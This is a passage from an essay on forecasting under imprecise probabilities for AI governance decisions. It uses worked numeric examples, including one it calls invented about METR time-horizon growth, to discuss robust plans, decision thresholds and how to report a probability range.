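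Their most interesting argument is that robust plans may not exist in AI governance. Someone who expects advanced AI within a few years might go straight into state politics, while someone who expects it in 30 years might spend a decade gaining expertise. A compromise could be poor in both cases. Suppose a short-term plan is worth 100 if C is true and nothing if P1 is true, a long-term plan is the reverse, and a compromise is worth 40 either way. The compromise is the gamma-maximin choice, because the lowest expected values of the short-term and long-term plans are 25 and 20. But at every probability of C, at least one of those plans has a higher expected value than the compromise, and tossing a coin between them has an expected value of 50. If the compromise were worth 70 either way, it would be the best plan whenever P(C) was between 30% and 70%. So whether robustness is a good aim depends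 on how good the compromises are.

*Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* supports both sides. It suggests that in this field the true hypothesis is often missing from everyone's list, as when most observers failed to foresee the rise of large language models. Yet it warns against abandoning probabilities for something like scenario planning, which may assume even more about the future. It also criticizes AI forecasts for rarely being tied to a decision. For example, a question about the number of AI papers published by 2030 may add to general understanding but doesn't help anyone choose what to do.

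Tying a forecast to a decision also shows how accurate the model has to be. For the precaution costing 10, a model's estimate of 50% for P(C) could be wrong by a factor of four and still lead to the right choice. For the precaution costing 50, an error of one percentage point could lead to the wrong choice. titotal's warning therefore applies fully to the second decision and hardly at all to the first. Few life decisions have a cost and a loss in the same units, so people will often have to estimate the threshold roughly too.

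### What an imprecise forecast should state

Ord notes that most people treat a named year as the point when they can start complaining that the event hasn't happened. A published range is at least as easy to misread. "25% to 80%" covers the answers that different admissible priors give, but it looks like a confidence interval. A forecaster can prevent much of the confusion by stating where the range comes from and which decisions it supports. The entries below continue the invented example.

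| What to state | Entry in the example |
|---|---|
| Event and end date | METR's 50% time horizon for the best model doubles every four months through 31 December 2028 |
| Evidence already counted | Readings through the end of 2027, all on trend |
| Prior ratios, with reasons for each end | C against P1 from 1/4 to 3 |
| Bayes factor and its assumptions | 1.35, with a plateau hazard of 0.3 per year |
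| Posterior probability of the catch-all | 0% to 30% |
| Resulting probability of C | 18% to 80% |
| Precautions that every prior supports | Those costing less than 18% of the loss they prevent |
| Precautions that no prior supports | Those costing more than 80% of that loss |
| Grading | Brier score of a number named in advance, with the scores of both ends |

The catch-all lowers the bottom of the range from 25% to 18%, but the precaution costing 10 is still worth buying under every prior. This assumes that the loss occurs only if C is true. If growth faster than C would cause the same loss, the precaution is worth more.

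The forecaster should also say in advance how the next results would change the range. Leaving the catch-all aside, six more months on trend would move the range only from 25–80% to 28–82%, so the precaution costing 50 would still be justified under some priors and not others. Six months without growth, measured with an error of half a doubling from a known starting level, would move the range to about 5–39%, and that precaution would then not be justified under any of the priors. An organisation that can wait six months might therefore learn whether to take the precaution, but only if growth stops.
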